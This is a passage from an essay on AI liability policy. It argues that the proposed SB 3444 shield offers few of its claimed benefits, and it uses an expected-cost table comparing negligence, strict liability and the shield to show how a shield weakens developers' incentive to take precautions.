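There is a reasonable argument for a better liability shield than SB 3444. Under negligence law, a developer's liability depends on whether it took reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that lawyers have struggled to say what that means for software. A developer may learn the standard only when a jury applies it years after the model's release. A statute could list the required precautions in advance, so that developers that took them would know they were protected.

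Clear limits could also make AI disasters insurable. Insurers set premiums by estimating how likely a loss is and how large it could be. If they can estimate neither, they may refuse to sell a policy, so a victim could win in court against a developer that can't pay. A legal maximum would at least settle how large the loss could be.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but supports part of this case. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since their findings could become evidence against them. This is a serious problem when society depends on developers to discover those risks. Stricter liability might also lead them to withhold useful models, because they would pay for the harm their models caused but receive only part of the benefit.

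SB 3444 offered few of the benefits claimed in these arguments. It let each developer write its own duties instead of setting clear ones, and unlike the nuclear industry's liability shield, it required neither insurance nor a compensation fund. It probably wouldn't have encouraged developers to investigate either. An employee's warning can turn carelessness into recklessness, so they would still have had a reason not to look too closely.

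The main objection to a shield is that it gives developers less reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent. It is worth taking because it prevents $50 million of expected harm. The table shows the developer's expected cost under each rule, ignoring any damage to its reputation and assuming it can pay any award.

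| Liability rule | Cost with the precaution | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, always proved | $20m | $150m |
| Negligence, proved one time in ten | $20m | $15m |
| Strict liability | $120m | $150m |
| SB 3444, if the developer is not reckless | $20m | Nothing |

The developer takes the precaution if victims can always prove negligence, but saves $5 million by skipping it if they usually can't. Weil emphasizes this weakness in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and recommends strict liability and broader punitive damages for advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite, where the company pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under SB 3444, the developer saves the full $20 million by skipping the precaution, as long as its protocol never promised it.

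Defenders of a shield can reply that lawsuits are a poor deterrent for the largest disasters. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that damages can't exceed what a company is able to pay, so a developer worth $100 billion has little more to fear from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one. That supports safety regulation and perhaps a cap near the company's full worth, but not protection that starts at $1 billion, which is less than Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in 2025.
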